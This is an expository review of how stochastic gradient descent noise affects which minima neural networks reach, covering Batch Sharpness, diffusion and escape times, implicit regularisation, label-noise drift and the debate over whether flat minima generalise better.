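If the full-batch sharpness stays below 2/η, another quantity must mark the edge for SGD. In *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev and Beneventano (2024) propose "Batch Sharpness". They take the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient g, then average over batches with weight |g|². In the example with curvatures 0 and 2, the flat example has no gradient, so only the curved one counts and the Batch Sharpness is 2. This equals 2/η at a learning rate of 1, the limit found above. The match is not always exact. With curvatures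 of 0.2 and 3.8, Batch Sharpness gives a learning-rate limit of 0.53 instead of 0.55.

They trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a ResNet on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. In each, Batch Sharpness rose to about 2/η and stayed there whatever the batch size, while the full-batch sharpness levelled off at a lower value, which was lowest for the smallest batches. Raising the learning rate or shrinking the batch mid-run made the loss spike before training settled again, even though the full-batch sharpness had been below both the old limit and the new one. This is good evidence that the full-batch sharpness does not govern SGD's stability. They tested only image classification, mostly at fixed learning rates and without momentum.

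Momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous update to each new one, lets GD stay in sharper minima but confines small-batch SGD to much flatter ones. (This β is unrelated to the one above.) For GD, Cohen and colleagues give a sharpness limit of 2(1 + β)/η. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports that the limit is 2(1 − β)/η with small batches and returns to the GD value with large ones. At the common setting β = 0.9, the limit is 3.8/η for GD and 0.2/η for small-batch SGD.

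### Escape by diffusion

Another account treats SGD as a particle shaken by random forces, which stays in a valley until a run of lucky kicks carries it over the rim. The usual model is a stochastic differential equation,

dw = −L′(w) dt + √(ηC/B) dZ

where one unit of time stands for 1/η steps and dZ is a random increment like the one in geometric Brownian motion. If C is constant, the particle spends time at each place in proportion to e^(−L/T), with T = ηC/(2B). When the barrier around a valley has a height ΔL much larger than T, the average time to escape is given by Kramers' formula from physics:

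time ≈ 2π/√(a × a′) × e^(ΔL/T)

Here a is the curvature at the bottom of the valley and a′ is the size of the downward curvature at the top of the barrier. The barrier height and the noise level appear in the exponent, whereas quadrupling a only halves the escape time.

Curvature matters far more if the noise is larger in steep directions, as we would expect with squared error. Each example's gradient is its error times the slope of the network's output, so the noise covariance C is the average of products of those slopes, weighted by the squared errors. Near a good fit, the Hessian H is the average of the same products without the weights. If the errors have variance σ² and are unrelated to the slopes, then C = σ²H.

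T is then proportional to the curvature, so doubling the curvature halves the exponent. If the exponent is 10 for a flat valley, it is 5 for a valley with twice the curvature and the same barrier, which SGD leaves roughly 150 times sooner. *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations* (Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) credits Zhu and co-authors (2019) with linking escape from sharp minima to this alignment of noise and curvature, and Xie and co-authors (2021) with a diffusion theory of how SGD selects flat minima.

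However, the noise is not always proportional to the curvature. Doubling the loss doubles the Hessian but quadruples the noise covariance, so any constant of proportionality depends on the scale of the loss. Zhang, Yang and Tu (2026), in *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature*, add that the standard argument for proportionality under cross-entropy holds only if the network predicts the training labels with complete certainty, which requires infinite weights.

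They measured the noise variance and the curvature within single fully connected layers of trained networks, along the 1,000 directions of highest curvature. The noise variance grew as a power of the curvature, with an exponent close to 1 for squared error and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. At 1.4, a direction with 100 times the curvature has about 630 times the noise variance. The exponent differed between layers, so no single power law describes a whole network.

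In their theory, the noise comes from the average of the squared curvatures of individual examples, which is a² + s² in the one-weight case. The same quantity determines Wu and colleagues' stability limit.

### The steady fluctuation

When a model can't fit every example, as with the contradictory pair, the weights keep fluctuating with a variance of about ησ²/2 for single-example batches. If C = σ²H, this variance is the same in every direction, because steeper directions have more noise but also pull the weights back harder. Along a direction with curvature λ, each step shrinks the variance v by about 2ηλv and adds η²σ²λ, so λ cancels when the two balance. Peyré (2026), in *The covariance of SGD iterates*, proves this for least squares at small learning rates, with a fresh example at every step and errors of constant variance, and warns that the equal variance depends on this noise model.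 With the exponent of 1.4 that Zhang and colleagues found, a direction 100 times as steep would have about 6 times the variance.

Fluctuations take much longer to reach the same size in flat directions than in sharp ones. At η = 0.01, they reach it within about 5 steps in a direction with curvature 20, but take about 5,000 steps in one with curvature 0.02. The fluctuations raise the average loss by ησ²/4 times the trace of the Hessian, so the same noise raises the loss more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one.

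In a direction with no curvature, nothing pulls the weights back. Mulayoff and Michaeli show that if the examples' gradients differ along such a direction, the weights follow a random walk along it with no average drift. Their calculation treats the loss as quadratic, and drift can appear when the curvature varies.

### Where the diffusion picture fails

The differential equation can greatly overestimate the stability limit. For a minimum with mean curvature a and spread s, the equation becomes the geometric Brownian motion used earlier for saddles, and the average of w² grows at the rate −2a + ηs². When both training examples have curvature 1, there is no noise, and the equation is stable at any learning rate, but real training diverges above 2. With curvatures 0 and 2, the equation gives a limit of 2, but the true limit is 1. The equation misses much of the instability because a continuous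 path cannot overshoot the minimum, as real training can.

Andreyev and Beneventano raise a related objection. Every batch has its own Hessian, but the standard equations contain only their average. They compared SGD with batches of 16 to GD with artificial noise in its gradient. With Gaussian noise, the sharpness still rose to 2/η. The sharpness levelled off well below that only with noise made by randomly reweighting the training examples, which changes the curvature as well as the gradient.

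This is hard to reconcile with the formula of Liao and colleagues, which depends on the noise only through its variance along the sharpest direction and so implies that Gaussian noise should lower the sharpness too. Both mechanisms may operate, with the artificial noise too weak along that direction to show an effect, but neither paper establishes this.

Artificial noise can lead training to flatter minima if it is added to the weights. In *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025) computed the gradient at randomly shifted copies of the weights, which makes the noise larger in directions of higher curvature. They derived a sharpness limit below 2/η, and the sharpness of several image classifiers stayed close to that limit.

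The diffusion account also has trouble at interpolating minima, where the noise fades as the weights approach the bottom. If such a minimum is stable, a run that starts close enough is likely to converge and never leave. If it is unstable, the distance grows exponentially, so leaving doesn't depend on an unusual sequence of steps. Wu and colleagues built a loss with two minima, both of sharpness 2. The examples' curvatures are both 2 at one minimum, and 0.2 and 3.8 at the other. With η = 0.7, SGD that started 0.00001 away from the uneven minimum left it and converged to the even one, while GD stayed where it was. A typical SGD step multiplies the distance by 1.2, so leaving takes about 60 steps.

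### Valleys that freeze and valleys that confine

Diffusion may matter more early in training, when the noise is strong and the barriers are low. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained networks on handwritten digits with SGD. At many points during training, they copied the weights and continued training the copy with GD. Since GD adds no noise, the copy settled in the valley SGD occupied at that moment. They compared the end points by checking whether the networks misclassified the same test images.

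Copies taken early ended in different valleys, and copies taken later ended in flatter ones with lower test loss. After a certain point, usually by the time training accuracy reached 100%, SGD could no longer move to a different valley, and all copies ended in much the same place.

They repeated this with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batches of 10 to 500. Higher learning rates and smaller batches delayed the freezing, even after adjusting for the larger steps, and led to flatter final solutions. Test accuracy varied little on this easy task.

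Their two-valley model explains why the timing matters. As training proceeds, SGD's long-run preference for the flatter valley grows, but it crosses between the valleys less often. In the model, the valleys are equally deep and the noise is proportional to the curvature. If one valley is twice as steep as the other and the escape exponents are 1 for the steep valley and 2 for the flat one, SGD is between four and five times as likely to be in the flat valley, and it crosses often. When training has raised the exponents to 5 and 10, the flat valley is about 200 times as likely in the long run, but leaving it takes some 3,000 times longer than before, so few runs last long enough to reach those odds.

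SGD can stay near one minimum even when only a low loss barrier separates it from another. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied low-loss paths between separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers. The loss was nearly flat along these paths, but the curvature rose sharply away from the ends. When they placed a network partway along a path and restricted SGD to that path, the network drifted back to the nearer end, even when the loss was slightly higher at that end.

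The drift was faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected if noise caused it. The weights fluctuate across the valley, and those fluctuations raise the loss less where the valley is flat. A theory based only on barrier heights would not account for this confinement.

### Which of the remaining minima?

Stability rules out some minima but does not determine which of the others training reaches. Suppose a model with weights u and v outputs uv and is trained on one example with input 1 and target 1. Every pair with uv = 1 fits the example perfectly and has sharpness u² + v². At a learning rate of 0.5, the stability limit on sharpness is 4, which excludes (4, 0.25) but allows every minimum with u between about 0.52 and 1.93.

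With very small steps, GD keeps u² − v² almost constant. Starting from (1.5, 0.5), it ends near (1.55, 0.64), and starting from (1, 0.5), it ends near (1.20, 0.83). Both minima are far below the limit, and only the starting point determines which one GD reaches.

The flattest solution, (1, 1), has sharpness 2, so GD can settle there only at learning rates up to 1. In *Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size*, MacDonald and Vidal (2026) prove how GD behaves near the flattest minima for a class of models that includes this one. Just below the critical learning rate, GD converges quickly to a minimum that is not quite the flattest. At the critical rate it converges slowly to a flattest one, and slightly above it the weights end up alternating between two points. So GD can come close to the flattest minimum without noise, but only at learning rates near the largest that works.

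For SGD, *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* proves that a global minimum is a possible end point if and only if it is stable. A stable minimum may still be an extremely unlikely end point. Wu and colleagues suggested that GD ends near its stability limit because sharp minima greatly outnumber flat ones, but they did not count them.

It is even harder to predict from the stability limits where SGD will end up. In their aeroplane-and-car experiments at a learning rate of 0.01, batches of 4 led to minima with a spread of about 100, although the theory allowed up to 200. Andreyev and Beneventano found that the final sharpness also depends on the path training takes. A run that started with a high learning rate and switched to a lower one ended flatter than a run that used the lower rate throughout. They consider it an open problem to calculate where the full-batch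 sharpness levels off. Whether flatter minima generalise better is a separate question.

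## Where does noise push the weights once the training error is low?

Once GD has brought the weights of the model that outputs uv to a point on the curve uv = 1, the training loss does not push them along the curve. Gradient noise can still move them along it, slowly but in a consistent direction. One way to find that direction is to work out the loss that SGD in effect minimises, which differs slightly from the training loss.

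### The penalty that comes from taking steps

If the learning rate shrinks towards zero while the number of steps grows, the weights follow a smooth path called gradient flow. GD with an ordinary learning rate leaves this path, because each step uses the slope at its starting point even though the slope changes along the way. For one weight, following the flow for a time η moves the weight by

−ηL′ + (η²/2)L″L′ + smaller terms

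while a GD step moves it by −ηL′ alone. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a slightly different loss whose gradient flow does pass close to the points GD visits. Their answer is

L + (η/4)(L′)²

The new term adds (η/2)L″L′ to the slope, and over a time η this cancels the unwanted term above. With many weights, (L′)² becomes the squared length of the gradient.

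For L = w²/2 and η = 0.1, a GD step multiplies w by 0.9. Gradient flow on L multiplies it by 0.9048 in the same time, and flow on the modified loss by 0.9003. At η = 1.5 a GD step multiplies w by −0.5, but a flow never crosses the minimum. So the modified loss describes GD only at learning rates well below the stability limit.

The penalty exists only in comparison with gradient flow. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* describes an experiment to recover the penalty's coefficient numerically. The experiment has to compare each GD step with the flow over the same time, because a GD step is equal to −ηL′, so comparing it with −ηL′ would leave no difference for a penalty to explain.

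Barrett and Dherin found that in the two-weight model, GD with a higher learning rate reaches a point on the curve with smaller weights. The penalty can change the route GD takes, and therefore which minimum it reaches. But because the penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, it does not push GD away from a minimum it has already reached. Barrett and Dherin also show that the local minima of the original loss remain local minima of the modified loss.

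### What batches add

Suppose an epoch consists of two batches with losses A and B. SGD first steps down A. By the time it steps down B, the weight has moved by −ηA′, which has changed the slope of B. Over the epoch the weight moves by

−η(A′ + B′) + η²B″A′

If the batches come in the other order, the last term is η²A″B′, so its average over both orders is (η²/2)(A″B′ + B″A′). Two full-batch steps would have given (η²/4)(A″ + B″)(A′ + B′) instead. Subtracting the second from the first leaves

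−(η²/4)(A″ − B″)(A′ − B′)

which is −η²/8 times the slope of (A′ − B′)². On average, then, SGD moves slightly further than GD towards places where the two batches agree about the slope.

Roberts (2018), in *SGD Implicitly Regularizes Generalization Error*, made this comparison between two half-batch steps and two full-batch ones. He concluded that sampling noise makes the weights drift as well as spread randomly. Theories that assume the noise is the same for all weights miss this drift, because (A′ − B′)² then has no slope. He reports no experiments.

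Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to any number of batches. After one epoch, the average position of the weights lies close to gradient flow on

L + (η/4) × (mean squared length of the batch gradients)

The second term is the sum of GD's own penalty, (η/4)|∇L|², and η/4 times the mean squared length of the gradient noise. For small batches, the noise part is about (η/4B) × trace(C), where C is the noise covariance for one example. When the noise part dominates, the strength of the penalty depends on η/B, the same ratio that sets the temperature. *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) gives a version for single steps, in which each step approximately follows the gradient flow on its own batch's loss plus η/4 times that batch's squared gradient norm.

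Smith and colleagues derive their result for the average over all batch orders, so it does not describe any single run. The derivation assumes a smooth loss and uses every example exactly once per epoch. Beneventano studies the further drift that this reshuffling causes when the curvature is large. The most demanding assumption is that the learning rate times the number of steps per epoch is small. With 50,000 images, batches of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64, that product is about 24. Smith and colleagues call the approximation extreme. They also note that the modified loss does not describe the oscillations near the stability limit, where the series behind it does not converge.

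They tested it anyway by adding the penalty to the loss. They trained a Wide-ResNet, an image classifier with wide layers, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs with batches of 32. At a learning rate of 1/512, the penalty clearly raised test accuracy. Its best coefficient was 1/64, the same as the best learning rate without the penalty. Without the penalty, the learning rate that maximised test accuracy was 16 times the one that maximised training accuracy, but with it the two rates were equal. The penalty therefore seems to account for much of the benefit of a high learning rate in this network, although the theory's main assumption does not hold there.

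A further experiment separated the effect of the penalty from that of the temperature by taking n smaller steps on each batch instead of one. To leading order, this leaves the temperature unchanged but divides the penalty by n. The best test accuracy fell from 93.5% with ordinary SGD to 88.8% with 16 steps per batch, whereas it should have stayed about the same if temperature alone determined the outcome. The experiment used one type of network on one data set, with a similar test on clothing images, and the paper warns that the penalty may not help everywhere.

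### Sliding along the curve

Now suppose the labels of the two-weight model are noisy. At every step the target is 1 + ε, where ε is a fresh random number with mean 0 and variance σ². Let e = uv − 1 − ε be the error. The slope of the loss is ev for u and eu for v, so the squared length of the gradient is e²(u² + v²). On the curve uv = 1 the error is just −ε, and the average becomes

σ²(u² + v²)

The training loss is the same all along the curve, but the modified loss grows in proportion to u² + v², which is also the trace of the Hessian there. Both are smallest at u = v = 1 and u = v = −1, so SGD should move along the curve towards these flattest solutions.

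This noise is new at every step, whereas Smith and colleagues assumed a fixed set of examples, each used once per epoch. The model is simple enough to check directly. A step changes u by −ηev and v by −ηeu. Squaring the new weights and subtracting shows that the step multiplies u² − v² by exactly

1 − η²e²

The terms proportional to η cancel, so gradient flow never changes u² − v² and GD with tiny steps barely changes it. The terms in η² shrink this imbalance between the weights whatever the sign of the error e. Near the curve e² averages about σ², so the imbalance shrinks by a fraction η²σ² per step, which is the rate the modified loss predicts.

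With η = 0.01 and σ = 1, the imbalance halves about every 6,900 steps, while disturbances across the curve die away within about 35 steps near (1.55, 0.64). Dividing the learning rate by ten makes the return to the curve ten times slower and the drift along it a hundred times slower.

This drift can also occur without sampling noise. Josz (2026), in *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent*, studies a noise-free method that divides the gradient by its length, so the size of a step doesn't depend on the size of the error. On the loss (uv − 1)², he proves that it converges to (1, 1) or (−1, −1) from almost every start, provided the steps shrink slowly enough. The drift depends on the weights continuing to step across the valley, and label noise is one way to keep them doing so.

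### The theorems for label noise

The same slide happens in much larger models. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, considered any network whose output is smooth in its weights, trained by SGD on squared error with fresh noise on every label. Let fᵢ be the network's output on example i. They proved that a point with zero error on the original labels attracts SGD if and only if it is a local minimum, among all such points, of

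average over examples of |∇fᵢ|²

For squared error this is the trace of the Hessian, up to a constant factor.

They illustrated the theorem with matrix sensing, where the task is to reconstruct a matrix from weighted sums of its entries. They used 2,500 measurements of a 100 × 100 matrix with only five independent rows. The training error soon fell to zero with or without label noise. With label noise, the test error also fell to zero, over a period inversely proportional to the square of the learning rate, but it stayed high otherwise.

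They also trained small ReLU networks on 12 points in a plane. Without label noise, five random starts gave noticeably different curves through the points. With label noise, all ten starts gave simple curves that were straight wherever the points allowed. The effect disappears when only one layer is trained. When that is the output layer, the reason is that the slopes ∇fᵢ do not depend on the trained weights, so the average is the same at every solution.

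The theorem covers only a short stretch of training, about η^−1.6 steps, in which the weights move a distance of about η^0.4. For η = 0.01, ignoring constants, the weights move 0.16 in 1,600 steps. This distance approaches zero as the learning rate falls, so the theorem cannot be used to predict where SGD ends up.

*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* removes this limit by linking many short stretches together. It proves that SGD with label noise comes close to a stationary point of L + λR, where λ = ησ²/B. The penalty R adds up a contribution from each eigenvalue h of the Hessian:

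−(1/2η) × log(1 − ηh/2)

The proof requires a smooth model, a learning rate some margin below the stability limit, initial weights near a point of low loss, and a condition that excludes extremely flat regions where the loss is not yet minimal. The bound on the number of steps grows polynomially with the required accuracy.

At small learning rates, each Hessian eigenvalue h adds about h/4 to R, so R is about a quarter of the trace. At larger learning rates, large eigenvalues add disproportionately more. Suppose a valley of equal loss connects a minimum with eigenvalues 10 and 0 to one with eigenvalues 6 and 6. The first has the smaller trace, and R is lower there for learning rates below 1/9. Above 1/9, R is lower at the second. GD would be stable at both up to a learning rate of 0.2, so the same label noise can favour either minimum depending on the learning rate.

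*What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) derives the limiting path. The valley's curvature changes along its length, so as the weights fluctuate from one side to the other, the slopes they meet do not quite cancel. This leaves a small push, of order η² per step, towards the part of the valley where the Hessian has a smaller trace. Nothing along the valley opposes this push, so it accumulates.

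After about 1/η² steps, the weights have moved a distance that does not shrink with the learning rate η. In the limit of small η, they move along the valley floor in the direction that lowers the trace fastest. If one unit of time is 1/η² steps, their speed is σ²/4 times the size of the trace's gradient along the valley.

This is far quicker than jumping into another valley. Li and colleagues cite a result that, under general conditions, the number of steps needed for a jump grows like e^(1/η). At η = 0.01, again ignoring constants, moving within the valley takes 10,000 steps and jumping takes about 10⁴³. So if low learning rates can lead to good minima at all, they must do so through movement within one valley.

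Their framework allows any noise, and the result depends on the noise's covariance. Label noise lowers the trace of the Hessian because its covariance is proportional to the Hessian. Noise of equal strength in every direction makes the weights wander randomly along the valley, with a drift that lowers the product of the Hessian's non-zero eigenvalues instead. A minimum with eigenvalues 9 and 1 has a larger trace than one with 4 and 4 (10 against 8) but a smaller product (9 against 16), so this drift would favour the minimum that is sharper by its trace. Adding such noise to the weights is therefore a poor substitute for label noise in experiments on flatness.

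### Small fluctuations are not always flat

With several outputs, even label noise can push SGD towards sharp minima. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) starts from the modified loss. Among minima with equal training loss, the modified loss is lowest where the batch gradients fluctuate least, that is, where their mean square is smallest. In the model above, this was also the flattest point because that model has a single output.

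The smallest case where they separate has three weights, u, v₁ and v₂, and two outputs, uv₁ and uv₂, with targets 1 and 0. Every solution has v₂ = 0 and v₁ = 1/u. Suppose the two labels have independent noise with variances s₁ and s₂. The noise in the first label reaches u through v₁ and reaches v₁ through u. The noise in the second label reaches only v₂, again through u. The mean squared gradient is then

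s₁/u² + (s₁ + s₂)u²

and the trace of the Hessian is

1/u² + 2u²

The first is smallest when u⁴ = s₁/(s₁ + s₂), the second when u⁴ = 1/2. They agree only if s₁ = s₂.

| Noise variance, first output | Noise variance, second output | u⁴ at the end | u | v₁ | Trace of Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 2.83 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.0099 | 0.32 | 3.17 | 10.2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 1.002 | 3.00 |

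In the second row, shrinking u reduces the effect of the noisy second output on the weights. But v₁ then has to grow to keep the first output right, which makes the minimum sharp. The flattest solution, with u⁴ = 1/2, has the same training loss, but its mean squared gradient is 0.73, compared with 0.20 at the solution SGD moves to. In the third row the noise is just as unequal but the minimum is hardly any sharper, so the sharpness also depends on which output is noisy.

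"Flattest" here means having the smallest trace. If flatness is measured by the largest eigenvalue, 1/u² + u², the flattest solution is u = 1, and equal noise does not lead exactly there.

Deep linear networks multiply the input by several weight matrices in a row. Xu and colleagues solved the general case for these networks when they are trained on noisy labels from a linear rule. Training ends at the same trace whatever the starting weights. If κ is the ratio of the largest noise variance to the smallest, the trace grows at least as fast as √κ and at most as fast as κ. The trace is always smallest when the noise is equal across the outputs.

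When the remaining errors are pure label noise, the mean squared gradient lies between the trace times the smallest noise variance and the trace times the largest. (The paper prints this inequality with the two quantities swapped.) If the variances are equal, minimising either the mean squared gradient or the trace minimises the other, but if they differ by a factor of 100, a minimum with a small mean squared gradient can still have a large trace.

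Their experiments with other networks agree with this. In one, a two-output ReLU network with 4 hidden units learned from one with 100. Label noise with a standard deviation of 3 on one output and 0.03 on the other led to a sharper solution than noise of 3 on both. Uneven noise also led to sharper solutions in a ReLU classifier for handwritten digits, where five of the ten classes had a tenth of the noise of the others, and in a small transformer with eight outputs, where one output had a noise level of 4 and the rest 0.04. In these networks and in recurrent ones, which process a sequence one element at a time, sharpness rose with the imbalance in the noise and then levelled off. Xu and colleagues attribute this levelling off to limited training time, because very uneven noise slows the drift.

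In each of these comparisons, the runs with uneven noise also had less noise in total. In theory, the total affects only how fast the weights drift, not where they end up, but the experiments do not separate the effect of unevenness from that of the total. The networks were also small. Xu and colleagues suggest that language models become sharper for the same reason, since some words are much easier to predict than others, but they did not test this on a language model.

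The cleanest evidence that noise causes the increase in sharpness comes from a three-layer linear network. Sharpness was rising steadily under SGD, and switching to full-batch GD stopped the rise. GD uses only the average label, and its penalty (η/4)|∇L|² is zero at every minimum. The result distinguishes this increase from progressive sharpening, which also happens under GD. The switch was reported only for linear networks.

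The theory also identifies the minimum of the modified loss without modelling the path SGD takes to it, and it includes only the leading-order effect of the learning rate. Xu and colleagues say the move towards sharp minima could weaken or vanish at high learning rates. The stability limits would be one reason, since SGD cannot stay at a minimum that is too sharp for its learning rate.

### Why the drift can stop

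Every version of this drift requires errors that persist. Suppose the two-weight model has a clean label of 1 and starts from (1.5, 0.5) with a learning rate of 0.1. Each step still multiplies the imbalance u² − v² by 1 − η²e², but the error e shrinks by about a quarter or more at every step. The imbalance therefore falls only from 2 to 1.997 and stays there however long training continues.

The same holds for any model that fits every example exactly. Its gradient noise vanishes all along the valley, so the modified loss is as flat there as the original. Smith and colleagues note that in this case the two losses have the same global minima. SGD may drift while the errors are still large, but it stops drifting once it reaches the valley.

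Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026) saw something similar in *A New Algorithmic Approach for Finding Flat Minima*. They trained a ReLU network with 512 hidden units on the noise-free outputs of a smaller one, so a perfect fit was possible. During 2,000 steps of SGD, the validation loss fell, but the largest eigenvalue of its Hessian hardly changed. The eigenvalue fell only after they switched to a step-size rule that keeps the weights swinging back and forth across the valley.

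In their analysis, the size of each step along the valley is proportional to the squared distance from the valley floor, so fast convergence leaves little time for flattening. The result depends on how the network's weights are scaled. With another common scaling, called mean-field, the same rule increased sharpness.

Ordinary SGD can produce these errors without artificial noise. Blanc and colleagues point out that SGD with +δ or −δ added to the labels at random is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set with two copies of each example, labelled y + δ and y − δ. The contradictory pair of examples, with targets 1 and −1, is such a data set. GD on the same data would not drift, because the errors on the two copies cancel in the full gradient.

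Real data sets often contain examples that a model cannot fit, and cross-entropy never quite reaches zero, so some drift is likely in ordinary training. The drift slows as the remaining errors shrink. In the two-weight model with a learning rate of 0.1, the halving time is 6,900 steps, as before, when the typical error is 0.1, and 690,000 steps when it is 0.01. Blanc and colleagues hoped that their theorem would extend to any data set on which SGD's updates stay large for long enough, but they did not prove this.

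## Do flatter minima generalise better?

Noise can keep SGD out of sharp minima, and in many models it moves the weights towards flat ones. This improves results on new data only if flat minima generalise better than sharp ones, an idea called the flatness hypothesis.

### Why flatness might help

Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Flat Minima*, based their argument on the number of bits needed to describe a network. They defined a flat minimum as a large connected region of weight settings where the error stays nearly constant. Weights in such a region need little precision, so they take fewer bits to describe.

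Suppose a weight lies between −8 and 8. We can specify it by repeatedly halving the interval and recording which half contains the weight, until the remaining interval is narrow enough. If the network tolerates a change of ±1 in the weight, this takes about 3 bits. If the network tolerates only ±1/64, it takes about 9. A network with 1,000 such weights needs about 3,000 bits in the first case and 9,000 in the second.

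Fewer bits help because a code of k bits can name at most 2ᵏ networks, which limits how well the best of them can fit the training set by luck. By a standard bound, if we fix the code before seeing n independent examples, then with 95% probability the error rate on new data exceeds the training error rate by at most

√((0.69k + 3)/(2n))

With 50,000 examples, the upper limit is 14 percentage points for 3,000 bits and 25 for 9,000, so the sharper network could still do just as well. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) also notes that the argument uses the description-length principle less directly than usual, since the principle normally favours the shortest description of the data.

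Hochreiter and Schmidhuber turned the argument into a training method that penalises the number of bits. They tested it on 200 noisy points in a plane, where the lowest possible error rate was 9.27%. Ten networks trained with ordinary backpropagation had error rates 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points above that, while ten trained with the penalty were at most 0.25 points above it. This result supports the claim that flatter minima generalise better, but it doesn't show that gradient noise finds them, because the penalty was explicit.

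Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, summarise another argument, that the loss on new data is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a flat minimum still has a low loss after a small shift. If the training loss is aw²/2 and the test loss is the same curve shifted by 0.1, the test loss at the training minimum, w = 0, is 0.005 for a curvature of 1 and 0.5 for a curvature of 100. This comparison assumes that sharp and flat minima shift by the same distance.

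### Large batches and sharp minima

The best-known evidence comes from Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They trained six networks with Adam until the loss stopped improving, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, and repeated each experiment from five random starts. To measure sharpness, they let each weight w change by up to 0.001(|w| + 1) and searched for the largest rise in the loss. They divided this rise by one plus the original loss and multiplied by 100.

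| Task and network | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 98.0% | 97.8% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Speech, fully connected | 64.0% | 59.5% | 1.4 | 311 |
| CIFAR-10, shallow convolutional | 80.0% | 77.3% | 28.6 | 707 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 89.2% | 87.3% | 8.7 | 925 |
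| CIFAR-100, shallow convolutional | 49.6% | 46.5% | 29.9 | 259 |
| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 63.1% | 57.8% | 12.8 | 422 |

Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks had fit the training data. Their loss rose steeply only within a small subspace, about 5% of the whole parameter space, and was fairly flat in most other directions.

Keskar and colleagues also saved the weights after each of 100 small-batch epochs and continued training each copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs ended at sharp minima with poor test accuracy, while later copies ended at flatter minima with better accuracy. This fits their explanation that small-batch noise moves the weights out of sharp valleys early in training, after which large batches can complete the training.

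In these results, sharpness and test error rose together as the batch grew. This doesn't mean sharpness caused the error, because a larger batch also changes other things, such as the number of updates and how far the weights travel. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) cites evidence that the accuracy gap comes from making too few updates.

In one of their own experiments, Keskar and colleagues trained the four convolutional networks on images that they randomly mirrored, rotated and shifted. The gap in test accuracy then ranged from 1.5 points in favour of small batches to 2.8 points in favour of large ones, but the large-batch minima were still sharp, at 104 to 469 on the same scale. If sharpness by itself lowered test accuracy, the large-batch networks should have done clearly worse than the small-batch ones.

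### Rescaling the layers

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, objected that most measures of sharpness depend on which weights are used to represent a given function. If a ReLU unit's input grows tenfold, so does its output. Multiplying the unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

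In the two-weight model that outputs uv, the sharpness u² + v² is 2 at (1, 1) and about 100 at (10, 0.1). If u is a ReLU unit's incoming weight and v its outgoing weight, the two settings compute the same function, so they generalise equally well although one is about 50 times as sharp.

Dinh and colleagues prove that any minimum of a ReLU network with a non-zero Hessian has an equivalent one, computing the same function, whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is arbitrarily large. In deep networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. Measuring the worst loss within a fixed distance fails too, because rescaling can shrink a layer until that distance is enough to set all its weights to zero. The worst loss is then at least that of a network that ignores its input. If flatness is the volume of the surrounding low-loss region, every minimum is infinitely flat.

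Rescaling also shows a weakness in the argument about displaced losses. Suppose we record the weight w in units ten times as large. The curvature becomes 100 times greater, but the shift between the training and test curves becomes ten times smaller, so the test loss stays the same. So we can use sharpness to predict the test loss only if we also know how large a shift to expect.

The objection is limited because training may never reach the rescaled copies. GD can stay at (10, 0.1) only if the learning rate is below 0.02, so among the minima that training finds, the flatter ones could still generalise better. One of Keskar and colleagues' sharpness measures is the worst loss within a random 100-dimensional subspace, and Dinh and colleagues found no way to rescale a ReLU network that makes this measure unreliable. By that measure, the large-batch minima were 12 to 84 times as sharp as the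 small-batch ones.

### Measures that ignore scale

One response is to use a measure of sharpness that rescaling can't change. Adaptive sharpness, proposed by Kwon and co-authors in 2021, lets each weight change by a percentage of its own size instead of a fixed amount. At (1, 1), raising both weights by 10% gives an output of 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. At (10, 0.1), it gives 11 × 0.11 = 1.21, so the loss rises by the same 0.022 at both points.

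Early results with such measures were encouraging. *Normalized Flat Minima* (2019) found that a normalised measure identified networks trained on random labels more clearly than the trace of the Hessian did. In larger networks with normalisation layers, which keep the size of each layer's signals steady, the trace no longer identified them. According to *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), Jiang and co-authors compared more than 40 predictors of generalisation and found that sharpness measures were among the best. But their networks were trained on small image datasets, and Dziugaite and co-authors later argued that the comparison method could hide a measure's failures.

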